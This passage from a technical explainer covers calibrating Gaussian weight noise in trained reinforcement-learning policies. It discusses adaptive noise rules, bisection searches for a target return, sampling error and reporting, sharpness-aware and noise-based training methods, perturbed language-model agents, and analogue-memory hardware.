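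The idea comes from the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a curve-fitting method that adjusts its own step size. Doubling σ takes about 70 updates, or about 3,500 time steps on Atari games, where σ is updated every 50 steps. If the policy's weights no longer changed, σ would drift until increases and decreases balanced. With a fresh noise draw for every measurement, they would balance when half the draws produced a distance above the target. The rule therefore controls the median distance but does not limit how large the distances above it can be.

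For continuous actions, Plappert and colleagues use DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy. Their distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two policies' actions:

d = √(mean of (aᵢ − ãᵢ)²)

Here aᵢ is one component of the original action, such as the torque at the left knee, and ãᵢ is the same component for the perturbed policy. The mean is over all components and a batch of states from stored experience. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 directly to the actions gives a distance of 0.2, so a target of δ = 0.2 produces weight noise that changes the actions by the same typical amount. The target was 0.2 for tasks with frequent rewards and 0.6 for tasks with rare ones.

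For discrete actions they use DQN, where comparing the estimated scores directly would be misleading. If the noise adds 5 to the score of every button, the scores change a lot but the agent presses the same button as before. They instead convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each button's probability proportional to e^score, so that a constant added to every score has no effect. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The target is

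δ = −log(1 − p + p/n)

where n is the number of buttons and p is the probability that an ordinary exploring agent presses a random one. This is the KL divergence between an agent that always presses the best button and one that explores in this way. With 18 buttons and p = 0.1, it is about 0.10.

When scores are close, the distance can be small despite important changes in behaviour. If a game has two buttons with scores of 1.05 and 1.00 and the noise swaps the scores, the agent presses the other button, but the KL divergence is only 0.00125, about a fortieth of the target for two buttons and p = 0.1. With gaps this small, a perturbed DQN could choose a different action in every state while the distance stayed well below the target. The separate policy output described in the previous section should reduce this problem, because its training pushes the probability of the best button towards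 1.

Plappert and colleagues put layer normalisation between the perturbed layers so that they could use one σ for every layer. For each observation, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, then usually applies a learned scale and shift. This stops the signals from growing or shrinking from layer to layer, which would make the same weight noise cause larger errors in some layers than in others. But it doesn't make σ comparable between networks. Doubling all the weights and biases that feed a normalised layer leaves its output unchanged, because the division cancels the doubling, but halves the effect of noise with a given σ.

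The TRPO version adjusts each noise draw separately. It first reshapes the draw using the curvature of the KL divergence, which shrinks the noise in directions that strongly affect the actions and stretches it in the others. It then searches along that direction for a step that keeps the average KL divergence within a limit. This gives tighter control than a shared σ, but the noise is no longer equally strong in every direction.

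Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, tried the multiply-or-divide rule on language models that learn from automatically checked answers to mathematics problems. They argue that the rule adjusts σ one batch too late, so a batch of hard problems can raise σ just before a batch of easy ones. Measuring the distance first and then regenerating the answers would nearly double the computation, and estimates of the KL divergence from a few answers are very noisy. Their replacement generates two answers per problem with the unperturbed model, and raises σ when the model is unusually confident and the answers are unusually similar. This slows training by about 8%, and it can't set the noise to a chosen effect because it never tests the perturbed model. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* doesn't use the rule either, and takes the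 size of the noise from a learned Hessian.

### Why equal changes in actions can cost different amounts

Small errors matter more when a policy balances a pole than when it controls a robot that can't fall. Plappert and colleagues found their results on two pendulum tasks very noisy, which they attribute to how easily a small change in the policy can cause a large drop in performance. A target of δ = 0.2 might therefore barely reduce the return on one task and eliminate most of it on another.

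Even on a single task, the distance d doesn't show where the errors occur. An error of 0.2 in every state gives d = 0.2, and so does an error of 2 in one state out of a hundred with no error in the rest. With the second policy, the robot might stay safe or might fall every time, depending on whether that one state is when it regains its balance.

How long the errors last matters too. Plappert and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah with weight noise and action noise matched by size. The agents with action noise soon settled on flipping onto their backs and wriggling forward, even when the noise was correlated over time. Those with weight noise began in much the same way but found a better gait. The experiment tested exploration during training rather than damage to a finished policy, but it shows that noise that changes the actions by the same amount can have very different consequences.

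Matching actions is still useful as a first step, because it can find a rough σ in seconds, which can then be the starting point for a search based on the return.

### Searching for a target return

The return usually falls as σ rises, so one can find the right σ by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. This is called bisection:

1. Choose a target, such as a mean retained performance of 0.5. Measure the returns of the original policy and of random play precisely enough that their errors hardly matter.
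2. Draw a set of noise vectors, say ε₁ to ε₂₀, and keep them for the whole search.
3. Find one σ at which the mean retained performance is above the target and a larger one at which it is below.
4. Test a σ between them, using copies with weights θ + σεᵢ. The geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two values, is a good choice because the right σ may be uncertain by a factor of 100.
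5. If the mean is above the target, replace the lower value with the midpoint. Otherwise replace the upper one. Then repeat step 4.
6. Stop when the remaining range is about as narrow as the sampling error allows, and test the final σ on new draws.

Here is an invented search for a mean of 0.5:

| σ tested | Mean retained performance | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.06 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
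| 0.010 | 0.76 | 0.010 to 0.1 |
| 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| 0.018 | 0.55 | 0.018 to 0.032 |
| 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.018 to 0.024 |

The estimate is the midpoint of the last range, about 0.02. With 20 draws and 10 episodes per draw, the six tests take 1,200 episodes, or up to 1.2 million simulated steps for the walker. Plappert and colleagues trained each of their DDPG agents for a million steps, so the search can use as much simulation as training did, although it needs no weight updates.

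Using the same noise vectors at every step keeps the tests consistent with each other. With new vectors each time, sampling error can send the search the wrong way. If the true mean at σ = 0.018 is 0.55 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.07, the estimate falls below the target about 23% of the time. The search then discards the upper part of the range, which contains the right answer, and never returns to it. Fixed vectors prevent such contradictions, but if these 20 directions happen to be unusually harmless, they will be so at every σ, and the search will choose too large a value, an error that only new draws can reveal.

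There seems to be no standard procedure for setting the noise so that a trained policy reaches a chosen level of performance. The nearest equivalent is the width Nisioti and colleagues used to compare ES with PPO, but that width is defined by a target share of failures instead of a target mean return.

Closer precedents for the search come from image classification. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 networks to find which measures predict the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. One measure is found by bisecting on σ until Gaussian weight noise lowers the mean accuracy by a set amount, with fresh draws at each step. Measures of this general type, based on a network's sensitivity to changes in its weights, did best overall. *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022)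 also bisects on σ, but limits the rise in mean loss to 0.1.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) instead tries a fixed list of noise variances, with 50 Gaussian draws, and keeps the largest variance that stays within a limit on lost accuracy. The list starts at a variance of 0.01 (σ = 0.1), which would be far too coarse for the humanoid policies because they already differed clearly at σ = 0.02.

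These methods are easier to apply to classifiers than to policies. A classifier can process the same thousand images at every σ, and a mistake on one image doesn't change the next image. A policy's return varies between episodes, and a single mistake can end the episode.

### Curves that rise again

Bisection assumes the curve crosses the target once. Suppose the mean retained performance is 0.9 at σ = 0.01, 0.45 at 0.02, 0.6 at 0.03 and 0.3 at 0.04. The curve then crosses 0.5 three times, and which crossing bisection finds depends on where its midpoints fall.

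A curve measured with few draws will often have such bumps by chance, particularly if each σ has its own draws. The bumps can also be real. If training stopped before reaching a peak of the return landscape, some noise will improve the policy. This may be why removing large weights raised the return of mediocre walkers. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks, but it raises this as a problem with an earlier method's assumption and did not measure it.

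*Weight Expansion* (2022) removes the ambiguity by taking the largest σ for which the change in loss stays within a limit at that σ and at every smaller one. In the example, with a lower limit of 0.5, this definition would give 0.01 on the four values tested. A rule that accepts the largest σ within the limit, regardless of the results at smaller values, would give 0.03. The stricter definition is safer for a claim about robustness, but checking it requires scanning upwards from small σ, because bisection skips most of the range. A practical compromise is to test five or six widely spaced values first and bisect only if performance falls steadily as σ increases.

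### How many draws and how many episodes

An estimate of mean performance has two sources of error, the choice of noise draws and the choice of episodes. If the standard deviation between draws is s_d and the standard deviation between episodes of one copy is s_e, then n draws with m episodes each give a standard error of

√(s_d²/n + s_e²/(nm))

Running more episodes per draw shrinks only the second term. The table uses s_d = 0.3 and s_e = 0.2 on the scale of retained performance, and every row has 200 episodes in total.

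| Draws | Episodes per draw | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.03 |

With ten draws, even an unlimited number of episodes would leave a standard error of 0.095. For a fixed total number of episodes, running each copy once gives the best estimate of the mean. But counting broken copies as well requires several episodes per draw, because a single episode can't distinguish a broken copy from a good one that had bad luck.

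The correct standard error comes from averaging each draw's episodes, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by √n, where n is the number of draws. With 20 draws of 10 episodes, treating all 200 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.025, less than half the correct value. Maran and colleagues tested action noise at ten levels, with 40 episodes for each of 20 random seeds, and computed confidence intervals from the 20 averages. The same design would suit weight noise if each seed also produced a new noise draw.

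These errors limit how precisely one can set σ. In the example search, an error of 0.07 in the mean shifts the estimated σ by about 18%. The last range was already this narrow, so more bisection steps with the same 20 draws would narrow it further without making the estimate more accurate.

The test on new draws also has sampling error. If the search finds a mean of 0.5 on 20 draws, another 20 draws at the same σ will give a mean between about 0.3 and 0.7 in 95% of cases, so a result of 0.4 is no reason to think the search went wrong. It's better to use about 100 new draws, which reduces the standard error of the new mean to 0.03, and to report that mean instead of the target.

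### A mean, a quantile or a separate σ for each draw

So far the target has been a mean, which can hide a mixture of intact and broken copies, as with policy B in the first section. As an extreme case, suppose there are four noise directions, and along each one the policy works perfectly up to some σ and fails completely above it. The four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08.

Any σ between 0.02 and 0.04 gives a mean of 0.5, with two copies intact and two broken. The mean is still a sensible target for an engineer deploying thousands of copies who cares only about their total output.

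A quantile target sets a minimum performance that most of the copies must reach. The engineer might require that three quarters of them retain at least half the original performance, which in this example allows any σ up to 0.02. This suits hardware with imprecise weights, where each device is one random draw and a good average doesn't help the buyer of a broken one. But quantiles are harder to estimate. If 10% of copies fall below the minimum, a sample of 20 contains about two of them on average, and quite often none or four. When copies fail abruptly, the quantile can jump from near 1 to near 0 as σ increases. A target such as "the tenth percentile should be 0.5" may then have no solution, and bisection will converge on the σ where the jump occurs.

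The third option is to give each draw its own σᵢ and search along each direction separately. In the example, these searches give σᵢ values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. This needs no more testing than the search for a common σ, because each step still tests every copy once. However, each search now depends on its own ten episodes, whose average has a standard error of 0.06, so the final copies need another test.

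A separate σ makes sense for a set of equally weak opponents, though equal average returns don't guarantee similar behaviour. A copy can retain half its performance by walking at half speed or by falling early in half its episodes. Near a sudden failure like those in the previous section, falling early in half the episodes is more likely, and the range of σ that produces this pattern may be very narrow.

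If the return never recovers as σ grows along a direction, one set of searches gives the failure rate at every noise scale. For example, the share of σᵢ below 0.02 equals the share of copies that would miss the target if σ were 0.02 for all of them. However, the copies are not a fair sample of Gaussian noise at any one scale, because the least harmful directions received the strongest noise.

### What happens when broken copies are left out

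Someone who is producing weak opponents will probably throw away the copies that can't play at all. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the remaining copies to show that the policy tolerates noise. An invented example with 20 draws per noise scale shows the size of the bias:

| σ | Broken copies (each scores 0) | Mean of the others | Mean of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
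| 0.04 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

Leaving out the broken copies makes performance seem to fall by only 0.05, but the true fall is 0.37. The bias also affects a bisection search. At σ = 0.04, the mean of the remaining copies is still far above 0.5, so the search would keep raising σ even though nearly every new copy failed. Redrawing the noise until a copy works causes the same bias, which is easier to overlook because the program may not record the rejected draws.

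Excluding broken copies can also reverse a comparison between training methods. If one method produces policies that either survive the noise intact or break, while another produces policies that all weaken a little, the first will look better once the broken copies are excluded. Excluding policies that had failed before any noise was added, as Nisioti and colleagues did, limits the claim to policies that had learned the task but doesn't hide damage from the noise.

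The quick check for output collapse in the previous section can save simulation time, as long as every copy it rejects counts as a failure. A sample without failures doesn't prove that failures are rare. If 14% of copies are broken, a sample of 20 will include none of them about one time in twenty.

A useful report gives σ, the layers that received noise, the number of draws and of episodes per draw, the share of copies that broke, and the threshold for counting a copy as broken. It should also state how the noise was scaled. For example, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) multiplies the noise in each array of weights by that array's standard deviation, which is a form of relative noise. An adequate summary could read: "absolute σ = 0.02 in all weights and biases; 100 new draws of 10 episodes; mean retained performance 0.48 ± 0.03; 31 copies below 0.1".

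### Weakening a policy with random actions

Reward learning has for years used policies weakened by different amounts, but with noise in the actions rather than the weights. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* introduced D-REX, which needs examples of behaviour ranging from good to bad. D-REX trains a policy to imitate a mediocre demonstrator, then weakens it: at each step, a random action replaces the policy's own with probability η. For simulated robots, it uses 20 values of η, evenly spaced from 0 to just below 1, with five episodes each. For Atari, it uses 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 20 episodes each. It assumes that episodes with less noise are better, and learns a reward function that ranks them in that order.

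Random actions are easier to calibrate than weight noise. At η = 1 the policy is random play, so any target between random play and the original can be reached with some η between 0 and 1. Weight noise has no such end point. As σ grows, the copy becomes a random network that may hold every torque at its limit, which can be better or worse than random play. Random actions are also chosen anew at every step, so each η gives only one weakened policy, with no variation between draws. With the spread between episodes used above, 200 episodes would give a standard error of 0.014 instead of 0.07.

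The ranking used by D-REX ignores how much worse each level is. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* measured this on five Atari games and five simulated control tasks, for agents from three training algorithms, and fitted an S-shaped curve with four parameters:

return = c / (1 + e^(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here y₀ shifts the curve up or down, c sets its height, x₀ is the noise level at its middle and k is its steepness, which is negative for a falling curve. The average R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, was 0.996, compared with 0.812 under the assumption behind D-REX. The position and steepness of the curve depended on the task and the policy. The good fit is much stronger evidence for the control tasks, which had 20 noise levels, than for Atari, which had five, because a curve with four parameters can almost always fit five points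 closely.

Using the fitted curve improved the learned rewards. When both methods used the same noisy episodes, the correlation between learned and true reward was 0.94 with the fitted curve and 0.86 with D-REX on HalfCheetah, 0.94 and 0.88 on Hopper, and 0.97 and 0.20 on a four-legged ant. The researchers also added Gaussian noise at nine levels to the joint speeds of a real table-tennis robot, and its performance clearly degraded from the lowest level to the highest.

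A fitted curve can replace bisection. Solving it for η gives the noise level for any return y within its range:

η = x₀ − (1/k) × log(c/(y − y₀) − 1)

All the measurements then contribute to the estimate, and the same fit works for every target. One could do this for weight noise by replacing η with log σ, but nobody appears to have tested whether the curve fits trained policies equally well.

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, added Gaussian noise to the hidden states of five language models instead of the weights. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes while processing a question. They scaled the noise to between 0 and 50 times the length of the hidden state. As the noise increased, accuracy stayed fairly level at first, then fell steeply and flattened out near random guessing. S-shaped curves fitted the results for all five models with an R² of at least 0.94. They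 used the curves to choose a scale of 0.2, where accuracy was within 2–5% of its original level. They wanted the noise to produce different lines of reasoning from the same model, so that agreement between them would indicate a reliable answer.

In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, they found that one model's accuracy was 71% without noise and 72% with noise at 0.2. The test had about a thousand questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the one-point increase is not evidence that a little noise helps.

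Jerge and Evans suggest that the steep part of the curve reflects a phase transition, a point beyond which noise overwhelms the model's reasoning. But the average score would follow the same smooth S-shaped curve even if the model failed abruptly on each question at a different noise level. Averaging returns over noisy copies of a policy hides abrupt failures in the same way. To detect them, an experimenter can fix each copy's noise direction and plot its return against σ.

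## Experiments in training policies that tolerate weight noise

Besides searching for a σ that suits an already trained policy, an engineer can change the training so that the finished policy withstands more noise. Evolution strategies do this by scoring copies of the policy with noise added to their weights, but most policies are trained with gradient methods such as PPO, which normally score only the current weights. Researchers have added weight perturbations to gradient methods in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the perturbation is random or chosen to do harm, and in whether the perturbed policy ever acts in the environment.

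### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2021 for supervised networks. It judges a set of weights by the worst result in its neighbourhood. For a policy, the aim is to find the θ that maximises

min J(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where the radius ρ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Finding the true minimum would take too long, so SAM approximates it with two gradients:

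1. Compute the gradient g of the objective at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, so that ε = −ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + ε.
4. Return to θ and apply the second gradient there.

Suppose the objective depends on two weights, x and y, and lies 50x² + 0.5y² below its peak. At x = 0.03 and y = 4, its slopes are 3 and 4 in size. With ρ = 0.05, step 2 moves the weights to x = 0.06 and y = 4.04, where the slopes are 6 and 4.04. SAM therefore moves x back toward the peak twice as far as ordinary gradient ascent would, and y only 1% farther. The slopes just beside a narrow peak are steep, so these larger updates tend to move the weights off it, while the weights can settle on a broad peak.

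Lee and Yoon (2025) added SAM to PPO in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. PPO collects episodes with the current policy, then uses them to estimate whether slightly different weights would do better. SAM changes only the update that follows, so the perturbed weights never control the robot. It selects the weights that look worst on the recorded episodes, but those episodes don't show whether a perturbed policy would tip the robot into a new posture and then fall.

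SAM's neighbourhood is also much smaller than the noise in the humanoid experiment. Lee and Yoon used ρ = 0.008 for Walker2D and HalfCheetah and 0.01 for Hopper. Their Walker2D policy has three hidden layers of 64 units and about 9,900 weights, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 would have a length of about 2, which is 250 times ρ.

Even for perturbations of equal length, the worst case and the average can favour different policies. Suppose two policies each have 10,000 weights and sit at a smooth peak in return. Policy A's return curves with strength 1,000 in one direction and is flat in all the others, while policy B's curves with strength 1 in every direction. The worst perturbation of a given length lowers A's return 1,000 times as much as B's. Gaussian noise, on average, lowers B's return ten times as much as A's, because the average drop depends on the sum of the curvatures (10,000 for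 B and 1,000 for A). SAM would therefore favour B, although A is the better choice if Gaussian noise is expected.

### From flat rewards to action errors

Lee and Yoon's theorem says that a policy with flat reward in weight space also tolerates errors in its actions. They call a policy E-flat if its expected return stays exactly the same under every weight change of length E or less, and falls for at least one longer change. They call it Δ-action robust if its return stays the same when any error of length Δ or less disturbs each action. The theorem states that an E-flat policy is Δ-action robust for some

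Δ ≤ ‖M‖E + (terms of order E²)

where M is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the mean action with respect to each weight.

The proof assumes that the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a fixed spread. A weight change ε shifts the mean by about Mε, whose length is at most ‖M‖E. This has the same effect as adding that shift to every action. Flatness means the weight change leaves the return unchanged, so the policy also withstands the corresponding action errors.

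This argument covers only action errors that a single weight change can produce, whereas the definition of action robustness requires tolerance of all errors up to a given size. If a walker is in the same posture at two different times, an outside disturbance can strengthen a torque the first time and weaken it the second, but no fixed weight change can do both. A guarantee would also need a lower bound on Δ, and the inequality gives only an upper bound, which would hold even if Δ were zero.

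A weaker claim holds if the network outputs the mean action directly. Changing its output biases then shifts the action by the same amount in every state, so an E-flat policy must tolerate any constant action error of length E or less. A flat radius of 0.008 would therefore cover constant torque errors only up to 0.008, far below the errors of about 0.2 in the experiments. The theorem is a reason to expect a connection between flatness and tolerance of action errors, but it doesn't explain the size of the measured gains.

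The proof's other assumptions are also strict. Small changes to k leave the return of the theory section's one-weight controller exactly the same, but a simulated walker's return will usually change at least slightly. The policies in the experiments also output the spread of their actions, which is fixed in the proof. Lee and Yoon acknowledge that a deep network's Jacobian may be large, and list common remedies such as penalties on large weights.

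The rescaling problem applies here too, because rescaling a network's layers can shrink E and enlarge ‖M‖ without changing its actions. The product ‖M‖E is therefore more meaningful than E alone, and a policy with a larger E isn't necessarily more robust.

### Results for SAM with PPO

Lee and Yoon trained five policies per method on each robot and averaged the return over 100 evaluation runs. They compared SAM with plain PPO, with RARL, which trains a second agent to disturb the robot, and with RNAC, which prepares the policy for the worst of a range of possible dynamics. PPO and SAM used the same ordinary settings. The table leaves out RNAC, which usually did better than PPO but worse than SAM. Each cell gives the return without the disturbance, then with it.

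| Disturbance | Robot | PPO | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian action noise, standard deviation 0.2 | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| | Walker2D | 4,883 → 607 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
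| | Walker2D | 4,957 → 782 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| | Walker2D | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → 5,134 |
| Noisy rewards during training | HalfCheetah | 4,820 → 3,688 | 5,620 → 4,617 | 6,530 → 5,990 |
| | Hopper | 3,150 → 2,945 | 3,124 → 2,993 | 3,505 → 3,377 |
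| | Walker2D | 4,780 → 2,204 | 4,388 → 3,085 | 5,120 → 4,226 |

Walker2D offers the fairest comparison because the two PPO variants' unperturbed returns are within about 5% of each other. Under action noise, PPO with SAM keeps 40% of its return, while plain PPO keeps 12%. With the heavier torso, PPO with SAM loses none of its return, while plain PPO loses 84%. On HalfCheetah, the SAM variant's unperturbed return is more than a third higher, so its advantage there partly reflects a better policy.

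A navigation task suggests how SAM achieves this. An agent had to reach a goal past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. Agents trained with PPO usually took the short route close to the obstacles, where a small error causes a collision, while those trained with SAM kept a wider margin. The upright and the curved hopper in the earlier study of failing episodes differed in much the same way.

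These tests measure average returns under disturbances other than weight noise, so they establish neither worst-case nor average tolerance of it. In a separate analysis of the weights, Lee and Yoon mapped the return along random directions and computed two measures of flatness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which describes the most sharply curved direction, fell from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2D and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. The low-pass filter measure, which averages over Gaussian weight noise, fell from 0.0269 to 0.00028 on Walker2D and from 0.00034 to 0.00018 on Hopper.

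The second measure is the paper's closest to a Gaussian test, and it favours SAM on all three robots. But it is a single number per robot and doesn't show how many noisy copies would still walk. Neither measure adjusts for the size of the weights, so larger weights could account for part of the improvement.

Some of the figures need checking. RARL's HalfCheetah policies have a return of 4,996 without disturbance in one test and 6,561 in another, and the tables don't show the spread between the five runs. Lee and Yoon also combined SAM with TRPO, but all twelve returns for plain TRPO in the mass and friction tests are identical to those for plain PPO, which looks like a copying error. Only the TRPO results under action noise are usable, and they resemble PPO's. On Walker2D, for example, SAM raises the return under action noise from 603 to 2,052.

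SAM needs two gradients per update, but simulation takes up part of the training time, so an iteration took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as without it. On Hopper, training to a return of 3,000 took 590 seconds instead of 547. The choice of ρ matters more than this extra time. On Hopper, 0.005 brought little benefit, 0.01 worked best and 0.05 made training unstable, although the paper elsewhere gives 0.05 as the best value.

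Researchers have since applied SAM elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses it to train language models to reason, and *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses it to train policies on corrupted data. Neither paper's goal is tolerance of weight noise.

### Random noise during training

A simpler approach replaces SAM's harmful perturbation with a random one. *Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) perturbs the weights only while computing the update. The unperturbed policy collects the data, so the noise doesn't disturb the robot during training. According to the paper's analysis, the perturbation adds a penalty based on the Hessian, which steers training towards flatter solutions, consistent with the second-order estimate from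 the theory section.

The abstract claims faster learning, higher returns and greater robustness than PPO on a range of continuous-control tasks, but gives no numbers and doesn't specify what the policies were robust to. Like SAM with PPO, the method evaluates perturbed weights on states that the unperturbed policy visited, so it can't learn from falls that only a perturbed policy would have. It shares its name, Robust Policy Optimization, with an older method from *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2022), which perturbs the distribution of actions instead of the weights.

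In *Regularized Parameter Uncertainty for Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Moure, Cheng and colleagues let policies with noisy weights control the robot during training. Each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and PPO trains both. PPO alone tends to shrink the noise towards zero, because a noisy policy usually earns less reward, so the researchers penalise every weight whose ratio |μ|/σ exceeds a limit, which was 10 in the main experiments. With that limit, a weight with a mean of 0.5 is penalised unless its σ is at least 0.05. In the two tasks for which the paper reports the ratios, no weight exceeded the limit after training.

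They tested the policies in thousands of altered environments, with different limb lengths, masses, friction or motor strengths. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | PPO with maximum entropy | Noisy weights, new draw every step | Noisy weights, one draw per episode | Noisy training, mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 530 | 662 | 670 | 665 | 694 |
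| Acrobot | 161 | 145 | 422 | 423 | 417 |
| Quadruped | 671 | 540 | 750 | 751 | 749 |
| Walker | 213 | 301 | 311 | 310 | 311 |

The last two columns are close to a direct test of tolerance. If they differ only in how the trained network runs, as the paper's wording suggests, then a fixed draw of noise at least a tenth the size of each weight lowers the score by no more than about 4%. That would be remarkable for a walking robot. But Moure and colleagues don't add the same noise to ordinary PPO policies, so it's unknown how much their training improves tolerance. The scores are also averaged over altered environments, including some where every policy fails, which could hide losses in the original environment.

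### Controlled noise for language-model agents

Wang and colleagues trained language-model agents with noise that acts during both the episodes and the updates. Training collapsed when they used ordinary weight noise. One reason may be that the agent must write commands in an exact format, so a small error can invalidate a sensible command.

Their method, SPrPO, instead perturbs channels, the intermediate numbers in the network's feed-forward layers. It multiplies channel c by 1 + ξ, where ξ is a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ_c. This has the same effect as multiplying every weight leading out of the channel by 1 + ξ. The error in each output of the layer is therefore typically as large as it would be with independent relative noise in those weights, but the errors in different outputs are correlated because they share the same draws.

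SPrPO gives sensitive channels less noise. The theory behind it requires that an update improve most of the perturbed policies and not just their average. The improvement varies between draws, and its estimated variance is at most

σ₁²S₁ + σ₂²S₂ + … + σₙ²Sₙ

where S_c is the average squared slope of the estimated improvement with respect to the noise in channel c. To keep this sum small, the method makes σ_c proportional to 1/√S_c. A channel with S = 100 gets a fifth of the noise of a channel with S = 4. The method also adds more noise when the gradient is large, which it takes as a sign that the policy has more to gain from the update.

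The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in two environments: WebShop, where the agent searches for a product and buys it, and ALFWorld, where it completes household tasks described in text. The baselines were training without perturbation, training with equal noise in every channel, and a version of SAM that perturbs channels. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

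| Environment | Test | No perturbation | Equal noise | SAM | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Undisturbed | 57.0 | 50.6 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| | Channel noise, σ = 0.2 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 30.1 |
| | 20% of channels removed | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| | Weights rounded to 6 bits | 45.2 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| ALFWorld | Undisturbed | 87.6 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 91.9 |
| | Channel noise, σ = 0.2 | 65.0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 75.9 |
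| | 20% of channels removed | 41.7 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| | Weights rounded to 6 bits | 87.0 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 91.2 |

SPrPO did best in every row. Channel noise matches the noise it trained with, but removing channels and rounding weights do not, so it tolerates more than one type of error. Nobody tested these agents with independent Gaussian noise in each weight.

SAM's results suggest that Lee and Yoon's conclusions may not extend to Gaussian noise. In WebShop, SAM did worse than training without perturbation, and in ALFWorld it was barely better under channel noise. This shows that protection against a worst-case perturbation doesn't always help against random ones. The results don't refute Lee and Yoon's conclusions, because the agents differ greatly from small robot controllers and Wang and colleagues had to reduce SAM's radius from 0.1 to 0.005 to keep training from collapsing.

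Perturbed agents fail in similar ways to the robots. In one WebShop episode, SPrPO's agent bought the right product. The ordinary agent with 6-bit weights found the same product and chose the right colour and size, but then kept clicking the size until the episode ended.

### Penalising unusual returns

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) try to stabilise policies without perturbing any weights. PPO normally uses a critic, a second network that predicts the expected return from each state. They replace this critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and lower the advantage when the distribution is very lopsided (high skewness) or has heavy tails (high kurtosis). This is meant to steer the policy away from states in which a few outcomes are extreme.

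They trained ten agents per method on four simulated robots. Like Rahn and colleagues, they measured how much the return varied after single training updates. The table gives the standard deviation of those returns. The rejection method also comes from Rahn and colleagues' study.

| Robot | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
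| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by 75% on Walker2D but raised it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues had predicted that it would help where the critic tracks the variation in returns poorly. The critic's correlation with that variation was 0.20 on Walker2D and 0.74 on HalfCheetah. These results fit the prediction, but four robots are too few to establish it as a rule.

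It isn't obvious why the penalty works. As written, it depends on the state but not the action, so subtracting it from the advantage leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. It could still affect training through PPO's limit on updates or by changing the variance of the gradient estimates. The perturbations are training updates rather than Gaussian noise, so the results are only indirect evidence about robustness to Gaussian noise.

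### Analogue memory

Weight noise is unavoidable on chips that compute with analogue memory. These chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a device. Input voltages drive currents through the devices, and the currents add up along shared wires to give a layer's weighted sums, without moving the weights to a separate processor. But the chip can't set a conductance exactly, the conductance drifts afterwards, and each reading adds a little noise. Engineers often model the setting error as Gaussian. It stays in place until someone reprograms the chip, so it acts like a single fixed draw, while reading noise acts like a new draw at every step.

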